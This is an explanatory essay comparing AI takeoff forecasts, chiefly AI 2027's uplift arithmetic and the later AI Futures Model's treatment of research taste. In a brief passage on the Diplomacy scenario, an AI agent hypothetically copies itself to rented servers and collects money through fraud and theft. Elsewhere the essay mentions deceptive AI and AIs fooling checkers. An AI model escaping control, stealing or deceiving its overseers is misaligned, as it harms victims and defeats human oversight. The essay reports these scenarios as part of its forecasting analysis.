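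Plateau also has progress levelling off by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate.

*Big AI* is a stronger alternative to AI 2027 because both scenarios start with AI agents that, by early 2026, have made research progress 50% faster than it was with 2024 systems. In one ending, *Silicon blackmail*, agents still can't come up with promising hypotheses in 2028, and the five dominant companies care more about selling products than about raw capability. AI has taken over much of the engineering but not the science, and American economic growth has risen by one percentage point.

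The 50% speed-up occurs in both Big AI and AI 2027, so observing it alone wouldn't show which scenario was unfolding. Most of the difference in speed between them comes from their opposite assumptions about research taste. Big AI doesn't explain why good hypotheses should remain out of reach for so long, and AI 2027 doesn't explain how AI learns to produce them within months.

In *Diplomacy*, AI accelerates its own development, but governments intervene. In late 2027 an AI agent copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mostly by fraud and theft. The scare leads to international cooperation, and in 2029 the United States and China agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but they don't restrict development inside the companies.

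In *Licensed utopia*, one ending of CFG's story, AIs at this stage are superhuman coders with the research intuition of junior human scientists. OpenBrain's AIs reach roughly that level in March 2027, nine months before superintelligence. In CFG's ending, a treaty signed in 2031 limits how capable a company's models may be, and member countries review the limit every year. By late 2032 world output is growing by 7% a year, and the story still gives no date for superintelligence. In the other ending, cooperation stalls, companies still can't release their best models, and their research keeps accelerating. A ban on release does little to slow takeoff, because a company can speed up its research with models it never sells.

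### Superintelligence in 2030 or in 2040

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, and Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a verified agreement to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which allows a cautious decade for making AI safe and spreading its power widely, with every step kept reversible.

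The times in the table run from each scenario's own first step, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Scenario | First decisive step | Steps in between | Time to superintelligence | Reason for the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, racing ending | SC, March 2027 | SAR in August, SIAR in November | 9 months | AI does more and more of the research |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | SC, March 2027 | SAR in August, return to weaker but more transparent models from October | 13 months | OpenBrain holds back until its lead runs out |
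| "Situational Awareness" | AI that can replace AI researchers, about 2027 | Millions of copies do research | Possibly about a year | AI does a decade of algorithmic research in a year or less |
| Plateau (AI winter ending) | None | Smaller, cheaper models and specialised tools | Not reached by early 2029 | Too little data, checkers that AIs can fool, loss of funding |
| Big AI (Silicon blackmail) | Agents speed up research by 50%, early 2026 | Agents run core business operations | Not reached by late 2028 | AI lacks good hypotheses and companies put products first |
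| Diplomacy (Licensed utopia) | Superhuman coders with a junior scientist's intuition, about 2029 | Detection of deceptive AI, then licences | No date by late 2032 | Treaty members decide when to raise the limit |
| AI 2040: Plan A | US–China agreement | A decade of restricted development | 2040 instead of 2030 | Governments limit the pace |

Plan A is meant to lengthen the takeoff. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, describes development taking perhaps a decade instead of a year, with companies in several countries scaling up slowly. A ten-year freeze on AI at its present level would also postpone superintelligence, but the takeoff afterwards might still last only a year.

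A rule could slow progress in AI 2027 by limiting how much OpenBrain uses its AI, even if the AI stayed just as capable. In June 2027 OpenBrain has an uplift of 10, so it makes ten months' algorithmic progress in one month. If an agreement capped the uplift at 2, the same progress would take five months. A forecaster who looked only at the technology would then underestimate the length of this stage by a factor of five.

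An agreement could also slow the approach to superintelligence while the economy grew extremely fast. Rodriguez and Cox write of growth "roughly doubling every year" under Plan A. According to a footnote in the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, world output grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production. That is 70% a year, or a doubling about every 16 months, far faster than the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

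The agreement is the weakest part of Plan A. The same reader objects to the scenario's assumption that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as part of a race with China towards superintelligence, saying that most politicians treat AI and China as separate matters. The reader also doubts that a government convinced of the danger would leave the technology in private hands. The AI Futures Project claims only that the plan is plausible enough to aim for.

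The agreement would also have to last. If it collapsed in 2035 without having limited chips as well, the collapse could lead to the late but extremely fast takeoff that Kokotajlo considered possible.

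## How does AI 2027 get from automated coding to superintelligence in a year?

For each step of the takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland divided the time researchers would need without AI by how much the AI available at that stage speeds up research. If a step would take people four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, the step takes about five months.

The human-only time is how long each step would take if OpenBrain had built a superhuman coder (SC) but wasn't allowed to use it for research. The company also couldn't enlarge its research staff, buy more chips or train a model with more computing power than it used for the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the step from SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is 4 years. They put the step from SAR to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) at 19 years, and the step from SIAR to artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 95. That adds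 up to 118 years of human research, which AI has to complete in about one year.

Dividing the human-only time by the uplift works only if both figures refer to the same stage of research, as Lifland explained on AXRP. The human-only time already accounts for good ideas becoming harder to find as research advances. The uplift compares researchers who have AI with researchers who don't, when both face the same remaining ideas. An uplift of 25 therefore doesn't mean 25 times as many improvements a year as people found in 2025, when many of the easy ones were still available.

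Kokotajlo and Lifland left out new chips because they take so long to build. Leaving them out makes little difference in a one-year takeoff, but it is unrealistic in a slow one, since nobody would spend fifty years trying to build superintelligence on 2027 chips.

### The arithmetic

The forecast gives an uplift of 5 for an SC, 25 for a SAR, 250 for a SIAR and 2,000 for an ASI. Because the AI improves during a step, no single uplift applies to the whole of it. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the uplift rise exponentially, so that equal amounts of progress multiply it by equal factors. Halfway from SC to SAR it is about 11, where a straight line would give 15. At the start of that step, a month's worth of human research takes six days, and by the end it takes little more than one. Adding up all these slices gives:

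calendar time = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

Here H is the human-only time in years, a and b are the uplift at the start and end of the step, and ln is the natural logarithm. For SC to SAR, the formula gives 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5 = 4 × 0.16 / 1.609 ≈ 0.40 years.

| Step | Human-only time (80% interval) | Uplift | Average uplift over the step | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 | 10 | 0.40 years |
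| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 64 | 0.30 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 594 | 0.16 years |

AI 2027 goes from a superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence in about ten months. The first step, to a superhuman AI researcher, would take only 3% of the total time if humans did all the research themselves, but it takes nearly half of the ten months because AI is still a fairly weak researcher at that stage. The last step, from a superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence, makes up 81% of the human-only time but takes less than a fifth of the ten months.

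Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median for ASI is April 2028, thirteen months after the SC. Yet their medians for the separate steps are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, slightly less in total than the ten months above. (They have 0.3 for SC to SAR because the 15% chance that the first SC is already a SAR lowers the overall median from 4 human-only years to about 3.4.)

The median total is longer than the sum of the medians for each step because the estimates are lopsided. Suppose a journey has two stages, and each is equally likely to take one, two or twelve months. The median for each stage is two months, but the median for the whole journey is thirteen, because at least one stage takes twelve months in five of the nine possible combinations. The estimates for the steps to superintelligence are lopsided in the same way, with a small chance that a step takes extremely long. Lifland gave a similar example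 on AXRP. His median dates for an automated coder and for top-expert-dominating AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was about 1.25 years.

The 80% interval for artificial superintelligence (ASI) runs from June 2027 to after 2100. If getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent AI researcher needed 380 human-only years, it would take about six calendar years, and the superintelligent AI researcher would arrive around 2033 or 2034. If getting from there to ASI needed a million human-only years, it would take about 1,700 calendar years. Kokotajlo and Lifland think a million is probably too high, but they keep it as a reminder that progress could conceivably slow dramatically without new hardware.

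In the story, ASI arrives nine months after the SC, but the dates were not calculated from either the ten-month or the thirteen-month figure. Lifland said on AXRP that the forecast influenced the spacing of the milestones but served mainly to explain the team's reasoning, partly because changing the speed of takeoff would have meant rewriting much of the scenario.

### Which steps carry the result

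Capping the uplift at a lower level and leaving everything else unchanged is one way to find out what the one-year figure depends on. The times below come from putting lower caps into the formula, and Kokotajlo and Lifland did not publish them.

| Highest uplift | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.85 years |
| 250 | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.38 years | 1.1 years |
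| 25 | 0.40 years | 0.76 years | 3.8 years | 5.0 years |
| 5 | 0.80 years | 3.8 years | 19 years | 24 years |

If the uplift never rose above 5, superintelligence would arrive about 24 years after the SC, in 2050 or 2051. Raising the uplift from 5 to 25 shortens that by nearly 19 years, and raising it to 250 shortens it by almost four more. Going from 250 to 2,000 removes less than three months. A critic would therefore barely change the forecast by showing that an uplift of 2,000 is absurd, but would stretch the takeoff from months to years by showing that the uplift can't get past 25.

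A ceiling of 25 would probably have to come from something outside the AI, such as a lack of chips for experiments. By definition, a SIAR has about ten times the best human's research taste, so it should otherwise have a higher uplift.

Human-only time also matters more in the earlier steps. An extra year of human-only work adds about five weeks to takeoff between SC and SAR, six days between SAR and SIAR, and only 15 hours between SIAR and ASI. The last step would have to require nearly 1,400 years of human research, over fourteen times the median, to stretch the whole path to three calendar years.

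The forecast of about a year therefore depends mainly on two claims. The first is that AI that can already code will learn research taste within a few human-only years. The second is that once it matches the best human researcher, further improvements in its taste will keep making research much faster. The enormous figures for the final step affect the forecast far less, except in the long tail of slow outcomes.

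### The fivefold speed-up from coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a superhuman coder (SC) would speed up coding about 100 times. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments, think about the results and decide what to try next. So they list ways in which abundant coding labour could get more out of the same chips, and guess a range for each.

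The largest gain comes from moving chips between projects. Suppose a company's best team has 20% of the chips. Giving it all of them today would make it perhaps only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start a new experiment as soon as the last one finished, and five times the chips might make it nearly five times as fast. A superhuman coder could also check each experiment for bugs and monitor it as it ran. Companies now often leave even medium-sized experiments running overnight unmonitored.

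They then made a similar list for SAR. Its figures are further gains, on top of the fivefold speed-up from coding.

| Source of speed-up | SC | Further gain from SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Moving chips to the most valuable project | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Catching bugs and stopping experiments early | 1.2 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
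| Research taste, from more researchers | – | 2 to 8 |
| Research taste, from better researchers | – | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots that all copies share | 0.8 to 1 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Result | 5.8 | 417, including the 5 for SC |

Multiplying the factors on the SC list gives an uplift of 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the estimate to 5. The uplift would be 1.9 if every factor were at the bottom of its range and 18 if every factor were at the top. The ranges are all guesses, and multiplying the factors assumes that their gains don't overlap, although several involve saving the same computing power. For example, a company that already stops its bad experiments early has less to gain from making them smaller.

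For SAR, the method gives 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland rejected because it felt too high. They mention that if the method exaggerates for SAR, it may also do so for SC, which is a reason for a lower figure. They also mention a reason for a higher figure, which is that the list doesn't count any help an SC might give with choosing experiments.

A survey from March 2024 supports the suspicion of exaggeration. Five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at their company had 30 AI copies of themselves, all working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates averaged about 5 times. But when they estimated each source of speed-up separately, the estimates multiplied to about 14 times, which is 2.8 times as high. If the list for SC is inflated to the same degree, the true speed-up is about 2 times.

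Even that would lengthen the takeoff only from ten months to fourteen, provided the uplift still rose to 25 by the time of SAR. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the 5, which is a weak estimate.

### How Kokotajlo and Lifland got 25 for SAR

After rejecting the figure of 417, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two other methods. One builds an estimate from an imaginary company whose researchers all work 30 times as fast but have no extra chips, so each researcher has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought.

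To estimate how much that would hurt, Kokotajlo and Lifland used an informal Slack poll in which AI safety researchers estimated how fast people would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median of the six answers was 60% of normal speed. (One person gave two of the six, for theoretical and experimental research.) Kokotajlo and Lifland reduced this to 40%, because research at the leading companies needs more computing power, and then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the computing power, where they got 22%. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so the speeded-up company makes progress seven times as fast. Their formula actually gives 26%, which would make the speed-up nearly 8, but this error hardly matters. Replacing 60% with 40% matters more, because the poll's own median would have given a speed-up of 14.

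They multiplied the 7 by 3 for having 30 times as many workers, and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. The 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, the figure from their survey of eight friends for a company of top researchers compared with one of median researchers. They took the square root because a real company already has some excellent people, so improving everyone else should give only part of the gain. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI may share blind spots. That gives 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

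The other method used the five employees' direct answers, which ranged from 1.5 to 20 and averaged 5. AI 2027 doubled this average because the survey had asked about overall AI progress, about half of which it attributes to larger training runs. Multiplying by the same 2.5 for better researchers gave 24, with an interval of 5 to 112.

The close agreement between the two methods, which surprised Kokotajlo and Lifland, is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods use the eight friends' estimate of 2.5, so an error in it would throw both off by the same factor. Only the estimate of 26 includes a reduction for shared blind spots. The employees had imagined copies of all their different colleagues, so their answers don't account for this loss. With the same reduction, the estimate of 24 would fall to about 12, and takeoff would last eighteen months instead of ten.

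An error in SAR's uplift affects all three steps, because Kokotajlo and Lifland got the later uplifts by multiplying it. If the later uplifts scale in proportion, the path to ASI takes 2.1 years when SAR's uplift is 8, the low end of the first method's interval, and about four months when it is 139. The published forecast includes none of this uncertainty, because the simulation treats every uplift as exact. If the human-only times are right, surveys of five, six and eight people can perhaps support a takeoff of between a few months and a couple of years, but they can't narrow it to one year.

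### Above the best human researcher

The tenfold rise from 25 to 250 comes from squaring 3.25, the eight friends' estimate of the gap in research taste between a company's median and best researchers.

Surveys can't directly measure how far research taste could exceed the best human's, since nobody has worked with a researcher ten times better than the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste varies a great deal among people and that returns don't appear to shrink near the top. It would be a strange coincidence if the best living scientist were at the limit of what is possible. They guess that the people of a thousand or a million Earths would include someone about ten times better, and that machines can take forms no human brain could. But they also acknowledge how uncertain this is, comparing themselves to a caveman who walks into the sea, notices the water getting deeper,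 and wonders how deep it is miles from shore.

In the comments on the blog post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks the best employees use computing power more like ten times as well as median employees. Crossing that gap twice would give a factor of 100. He considers this extrapolation reasonable because he sees no sign of a slowdown within the human range.

The argument makes it plausible that research taste can exceed the human maximum. It gives much less reason to expect research to go ten times faster as a result, because squaring the survey figure also squares any error in it. If the true gap is 2, a SIAR has four times a SAR's uplift instead of ten. As the ceilings showed, removing this rise entirely would add about four years.

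The uplift of 2,000 for ASI comes from similar reasoning. Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated that the jump from SIAR to ASI was 1.25 times as large as the one from SAR to SIAR. That would multiply the uplift by nearly 18, but they cut this to 8 because they expected diminishing returns. The choice hardly matters, because with 18 the final step would take about six and a half weeks instead of eight.

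### How long would people take?

The human-only times have the least evidence behind them of all the inputs. On AXRP, Lifland called them the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied some of the ideas, and Lifland extrapolated these to further milestones. In December 2025, they added a disclaimer that the whole forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment, which they consider unavoidable with so little evidence.

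People can at least picture the work that makes up the 4 years from SC to SAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess 2 years if the SC lacks only suitable training exercises and these need no more computing power than before. They guess about 5 if the exercises need much more computing power, since people would first have to make training more efficient. They also guess about 5 if the obstacle is an unsolved scientific problem, such as getting an AI to learn from far fewer examples. They expect years instead of decades mainly because AI researchers have overcome several such barriers in the past decade, for example in game-playing systems. The analogy is reasonable, but it could as easily support 8 years as 4, and with 8 years takeoff would last about fifteen months.

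Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate the 19 years from SAR to SIAR by first measuring all past research in years of work at the 2025 level. They estimate that the total would be about 10 when AI first matched OpenBrain's median researcher, and guess that people would need another 5 years to get from there to a SAR. That would bring the total to 15, or 1.5 times what it was. By definition, the gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so they multiply the total by 1.5 twice more, which gives 33.75, an increase of about 19 years.

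The assumption is that every doubling of cumulative research raises the value of AI research labour by the same factor. The variable *r*, the returns to research, is the number of times this value doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. In this example, cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 of a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the value of AI research labour grows about fivefold over the same period, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives an *r* of about 4, so a 19% increase in cumulative research would double the value of AI research labour.

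When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without new chips. At exactly 1, doublings come at a steady pace, and below 1 they take longer and longer. An r of 4 is high. Tom Davidson, who built an earlier economic model of takeoff, used 2 in 2022 and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend a higher value by arguing that better algorithms not only reach old results with less computing power, but also make possible things that older methods could not have done with any amount of it.

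But the 4 comes from the guess that people would need 5 years to get from a median AI researcher to a SAR. If they needed 10, research would double from 10 to 20 years, r would be 2.3, and SAR to SIAR would take 60 human-only years instead of 19. SIAR to ASI would then take about 560, and the whole takeoff would last about 2.3 years. The wide 80% interval for SAR to SIAR also comes from this guess. Kokotajlo and Lifland's range for the 5 years is 1 to 25, and putting those values into the formula gives 2.3 and 394, close to the published range of 2.3 to 380.

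*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the December post that introduced the group's newer model, calls r "crudely estimated". It also gives the values of r implied by combining the old forecast's human-only times and uplifts, which are 2.77 for one part of the path and 1.56 for another. These are lower than 4 largely because Kokotajlo and Lifland used a gap of 5 between median and best researchers to estimate r, but 3.25 to set the uplift for SIAR. At 2.77, each doubling of uplift takes 64% as long as the one before, and at 1.56 it takes 78% as long. Progress still accelerates at these values, but less sharply than it would with an r of 4.

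For the step from SIAR to ASI, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same formula again but raised the size of the jump from 1.25 to 1.5, with an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5. With central values for everything else, a jump of 1.5 gives about 80 human-only years and a jump of 7.5 gives nearly 15,000. Their simulation also varies the other inputs, so it gives a median of 95 years and an upper end of a million.

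*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* singles out this final step as a chain of guesses with no second method to check them. It argues that an error in one guess carries over to the next, so confidence in the total should be much lower than confidence in any single step. Its other main objection is to the uplifts, because parts of research may be hard to speed up. In the comments, though, Greenblatt suggested that the critic mostly disagreed with the human-only times, and the critic agreed.

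Another reader of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected to the assumption that skill at AI research would carry over to almost everything else. The AI 2027 team replied that the ability to pursue long, varied projects should transfer well, and that an AI that learned from very few examples could pick up the rest quickly. They admitted that they hadn't got around to justifying this properly in the forecast. The omission is forgivable at the median, because even a tenfold error in the 95 years would add less than a year and a half to takeoff. But if skills transferred very badly, the error could be far more than tenfold.

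### The slower FutureSearch estimates

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch for estimates. Four of them gave a combined median of 0.55 years from SC to SAR, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. Three also estimated the time from SAR to SIAR, assuming SAR arrived in 2027. Their combined median was one year, again compared with 0.3. They published no forecast for SIAR to ASI. With the original 0.16 years for that step, the medians add up to 1.7 years, about twice the original total.

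The forecasters' combined estimate of the human-only time from SAR to SIAR was 11.5 years, well below the original 19. Doing that much research in one year requires an average uplift of only 11.5, whereas Kokotajlo and Lifland put the uplift at 25 when the step begins. The comparison is rough because it divides one combined median by another, but it suggests that the forecasters doubted the speed-up much more than the amount of work.

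Although their median was slower than the original forecast's, they thought a very slow takeoff less likely. Their upper estimate for getting from SAR to SIAR was 27 human-only years and 2.1 calendar years, compared with 380 and about six in the original forecast.

In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025) explain why FutureSearch expected slower progress. Real-world experiments can take weeks to years, and researchers need extensive knowledge of their organisation that an AI may lack. FutureSearch also doubted that many leading companies would devote most of their resources to AI for internal use, given how much OpenAI talked about consumer revenue. A company that used its chips to serve customers could have a SAR and still speed up research by much less than a factor of 25. If the early steps took longer than AI 2027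 projects, governments would have more time to intervene before the later ones.

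## Why does the revised forecast depend on skill at choosing experiments?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate forecasts of timelines and takeoff with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. The older takeoff forecast relied on guesses about how many years people would need to get from each milestone to the next. The new model calculates the pace of research from a company's staff, its chips and the abilities of its AI. In the model, AI that writes all the code speeds up research only until the company runs short of computing power for experiments. AI that chooses better experiments gets more out of the same chips, so the length of takeoff depends mainly on how quickly AI acquires this skill, called research taste.

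### The three stages

In the first stage, AI takes over coding, ending with an automated coder (AC). In the second, its research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, making it a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In the third, human researchers are obsolete and AI keeps improving itself, passing superintelligence (ASI) before it nears the limits of intelligence.

The same equations apply throughout. Effective compute determines the share of coding that AI can do and how good its taste is. Coding labour and experiment compute determine how many experiments the company completes, and taste determines how much it learns from each one. The results make the company's software more efficient, which raises effective compute (software efficiency times training compute), and the calculation repeats.

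The second stage is short if automated coding greatly speeds up research, if the first AC already has good taste, or if taste improves quickly from then on. The third stage varies most in length. In some runs ASI follows SAR within months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls and the company needs many more chips to reach ASI.

### Why faster coding is not enough

A company has to wait for its experiments however fast AI writes code. Lifland recalled on AXRP that, in the model, unlimited coding labour makes research about 15 times as fast if chips and skill at choosing experiments stay the same. This limit is very uncertain, and the model's 90% interval runs from 2 to about 200 times.

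The ceiling comes from the formula for experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes experiments:

X = (α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both set to 1 at their starting level. The weight α reflects how much compute matters, and ρ reflects how easily labour can replace it. The modellers' median for ρ is about −0.155, and any value below zero means that neither input can fully replace the other. A ceiling of 15 then requires an α of about 0.66. With these values, ten times as much coding labour doubles throughput, a hundred times as much raises it 3.5-fold, and a thousand times as much raises it 5.2-fold.

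Even these gains take more coders than they appear to, because people and AIs working in parallel duplicate each other's work and wait for each other. The model therefore reduces any increase in their number to about its square root, so a company would need a hundred times as many coders to double its throughput.

The modellers set these values by considering human researchers with far more or far less computing power than they have now. A superhuman researcher might learn to get the same answer from a smaller experiment, which would raise the ceiling.

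Taste enters the model differently:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

If the company's skill at choosing experiments becomes five times as good, it gets five times as much research effort from the same chips and code. This skill also has a limit, but the modellers put it far above the human range.

In the model, an AI replaces the researchers whose taste in experiments it has surpassed, starting with the weakest, and the company's taste is the average of everyone who remains. The gain is therefore small at first and grows quickly once the AI has passed the best people. One objection is that an average undervalues top scientists, who set the direction for hundreds of others. If a few excellent people already make the important choices, an AI with the taste of a median researcher adds even less than the model assumes, and more of the gain comes later. The group had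 meant to change the averaging but ran out of time.

### When better taste speeds up its own improvement

Better taste makes research more productive, which makes software more efficient, which gives the next AI better taste. But the easy discoveries come first, so each further gain takes more research. Lifland compares these two effects by asking what goes into and comes out of a tenfold gain in software efficiency:

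- The gain improves AI's taste, which raises research effort by *m* orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
- To achieve the gain, the company must increase its *research stock*, the total of all research effort so far, by *β* (beta) orders of magnitude.

If m is larger than β, taste alone is enough to make progress accelerate, with no new chips and no further gains in coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity. Its median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. With those values, software that is ten times as efficient gives AI 1.77 times as much taste, but the company needs 2.07 times as much research stock to reach that efficiency, so taste grows slightly too slowly to make progress accelerate by itself.

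The ratio m/β is a version of r, the returns to research, that counts only taste. The condition m > β therefore resembles the condition r > 1 in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which models the same feedback loop without treating taste separately.

How fast progress speeds up or slows down depends on *b*, the time that one doubling of research uplift takes divided by the time the previous doubling took:

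b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case, the company has to multiply its research stock by about 2.4 to double its uplift through taste. Each doubling takes 2.4 times as much research as the last, but the AI doing the research is only twice as productive. Dividing 2.4 by 2 gives a b of 1.2, so each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In AI 2027, b was about 0.7.

The table gives the total time for several doublings if the first takes three months. Ten doublings multiply uplift by 1,024. AI 2027's rise in uplift from 5 to 2,000 would take between eight and nine doublings.

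| b | Two doublings | Five doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the lowest possible in the model) | 4.5 months | 5.8 months | 6.0 months |
| 0.7 (AI 2027) | 5.1 months | 8.3 months | 9.7 months |
| 1.0 | 6.0 months | 15 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 (December 2025 median) | 6.6 months | 22 months | 6.5 years |

The paths for 0.7 and 1.2 are only six weeks apart after two doublings, but more than five and a half years apart after ten. People inside a company might therefore see its research become four times as fast and still not know which path they were on.

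### Estimating how fast taste improves

The group estimates m from two quantities. The first is the gap in taste between the median and the best researcher at a leading company, which the group estimates mainly by asking people. In December 2025, Lifland's median estimate of this gap was 3.7 times. The second is how much progress AI needs to cross the gap. To estimate this, the group looked at other skills in which AI has already moved through the human range and assumed that taste would improve at a similar rate.

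That comparison could make the estimate too fast. People can track AI's progress through the human range only in skills they know how to score, and skills that are easy to score are usually easier to train. Research taste is hard to score because the results of a good choice may take months to appear.

The group estimates β by starting the simulation in the past (Lifland thought in 2012 or 2015) and looking for a value that fits the software progress since then. For example, if research stock had doubled in a period when software became ten times as efficient, β would be about 0.3. On AXRP, Lifland contrasted this with earlier models, whose builders made very crude estimates or borrowed values from other fields.

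Under the December medians, an AI with the taste of a median researcher needs nearly 200 times as much effective compute to match the best researcher. If all of that gain came from software, research stock would have to grow more than fivefold. Taste improves more slowly under these medians than AI 2027 had implied, and the AI Futures Project attributes most of the slowdown in its takeoff forecast to this change.

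The model assumes that each standard deviation multiplies taste by the same factor, both within the human range and above it. A survey of twelve people roughly supported this for the upper half of researchers. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median and has 3.7 times the median taste, one nine standard deviations above would have 3.7³ times as much, or about 51 times. No one has any evidence on whether the pattern holds above the human range, though the model makes the gains shrink as taste nears its limit.

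### What the simulations show

The AI Futures Project ran the model many times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range. With Lifland's ranges, successive doublings get faster through taste alone in 38% of runs. In 17% of runs they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. The median run falls short of a taste-only explosion, but would reach one if m were only 27% higher.

Takeoff can be fast even when taste alone would not make it so, because the model also includes new chips added over time, which AI 2027's takeoff forecast left out, and small continued improvements in coding. As a result, 38% of runs get from a superhuman coder (SC) to ASI as fast as AI 2027's median, though only 17% have a b as low as AI 2027's. New chips also shorten the slowest takeoffs, since a company whose software progress stalls can still advance as it gets more computing power.

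Lifland then adjusted the results by judgement:

| Time from AC to ASI | Model | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Under one year | 26% | 30% |
| Under three years | 43% | 60% |

Lifland raised the three-year figure much more, because of what the model omits. AI could speed up the design and manufacture of chips, and then the rest of the economy. Factories take longer to change than software, so this might have some effect within a year but would have far more within three. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also turn to research that needs fewer chips. Lifland thought that the model's unknown mistakes would, on average, have made takeoff look too fast, but that these omissions outweighed them. His median from AC to ASI was about two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of more than ten.

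Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment. He called the model the best available model of an intelligence explosion, but trusted it less on takeoff than on timelines because so few people have studied takeoff. He also doubted that 2026 would bring much evidence about takeoff, and expected arguments about how to model it to matter more than better parameter estimates. He wanted to reconsider the assumption that experiment compute would be the main bottleneck, since some steps may take a long time however many chips a company has.

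METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, suggests how much of the speedup would remain without any special gain from taste. Its model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. It assumes that people work only on the tasks AI can't yet do, so labour becomes twice as productive when AI can do half the tasks and 100 times as productive when it can do 99%. The share of tasks AI can do never reaches 100% in this model.

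Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, and in most runs research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. These figures are compatible with the ceiling of 15 because that ceiling applies to a company with a fixed supply of chips, while in Kwa's model the supply keeps growing and extra labour always helps. He concludes that AI could become extremely powerful in the 2030s even if superhuman taste never arrives. But he offers the model as a forecast of timelines, not of takeoff, because superhuman taste could make the later steps much faster than his equations allow.

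### Why an early start goes with a fast takeoff

Of the runs in which an SC arrives in 2027, 35% have a b below AI 2027's, about twice the share among all runs. Lifland says this is because both periods depend on how much capability a company gets from a given amount of computing power and research. If AI learns to do all the coding by 2027, it will have needed less of both than most forecasters expected, and will probably need less for the remaining steps too.

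Part of the link also comes from the modellers' assumption that coding and taste improve at related rates. This is plausible if both skills depend on general reasoning, but the simulation can't be evidence for a link it assumes. If coding is easy to train because a computer can check the answer, while taste is hard to train because nobody can check it, a very early AC might be followed by a long wait for a SAR.

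### The error about diminishing returns

The new model also forecasts automated coding later. With median settings, the simpler of AI 2027's two timelines models, assuming time horizons grew faster than exponentially, forecast an SC in January 2027, while the new model forecast one in December 2031. The largest part of the five-year difference, about two years, came from the new model's assumption that AI has a smaller effect on research before an SC arrives.

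Part of this corrected a mistake in the older timelines model, which assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for as long as the uplift lasted. That is true only when the uplift begins, because the company then uses up the easy discoveries sooner and each later one takes more work. Lifland said on AXRP that an AI that would speed up today's research a million times would still make very little progress if algorithms were already close to their limits.

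The new model's equation for software efficiency, S, includes this effect:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Suppose AI permanently doubles research effort, which was already growing steadily. The growth rate of S doubles at first. As S pulls ahead of where it would have been, S^β rises too, and the growth rate gradually returns to its old level. With a β of 0.315, software ends up about nine times as efficient as it would have been without AI, but improves at the same rate. In the old model, the lead would have kept growing indefinitely. Software progress keeps accelerating only if uplift keeps rising.

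AI 2027's takeoff forecast did not contain this error, because its human-only times already allowed for harder discoveries. The older timelines model did contain it, and also had uplift rising too early on the way to the SC, partly because of a bug and partly because of an optimistic choice about how to interpolate between 2025 and that milestone.

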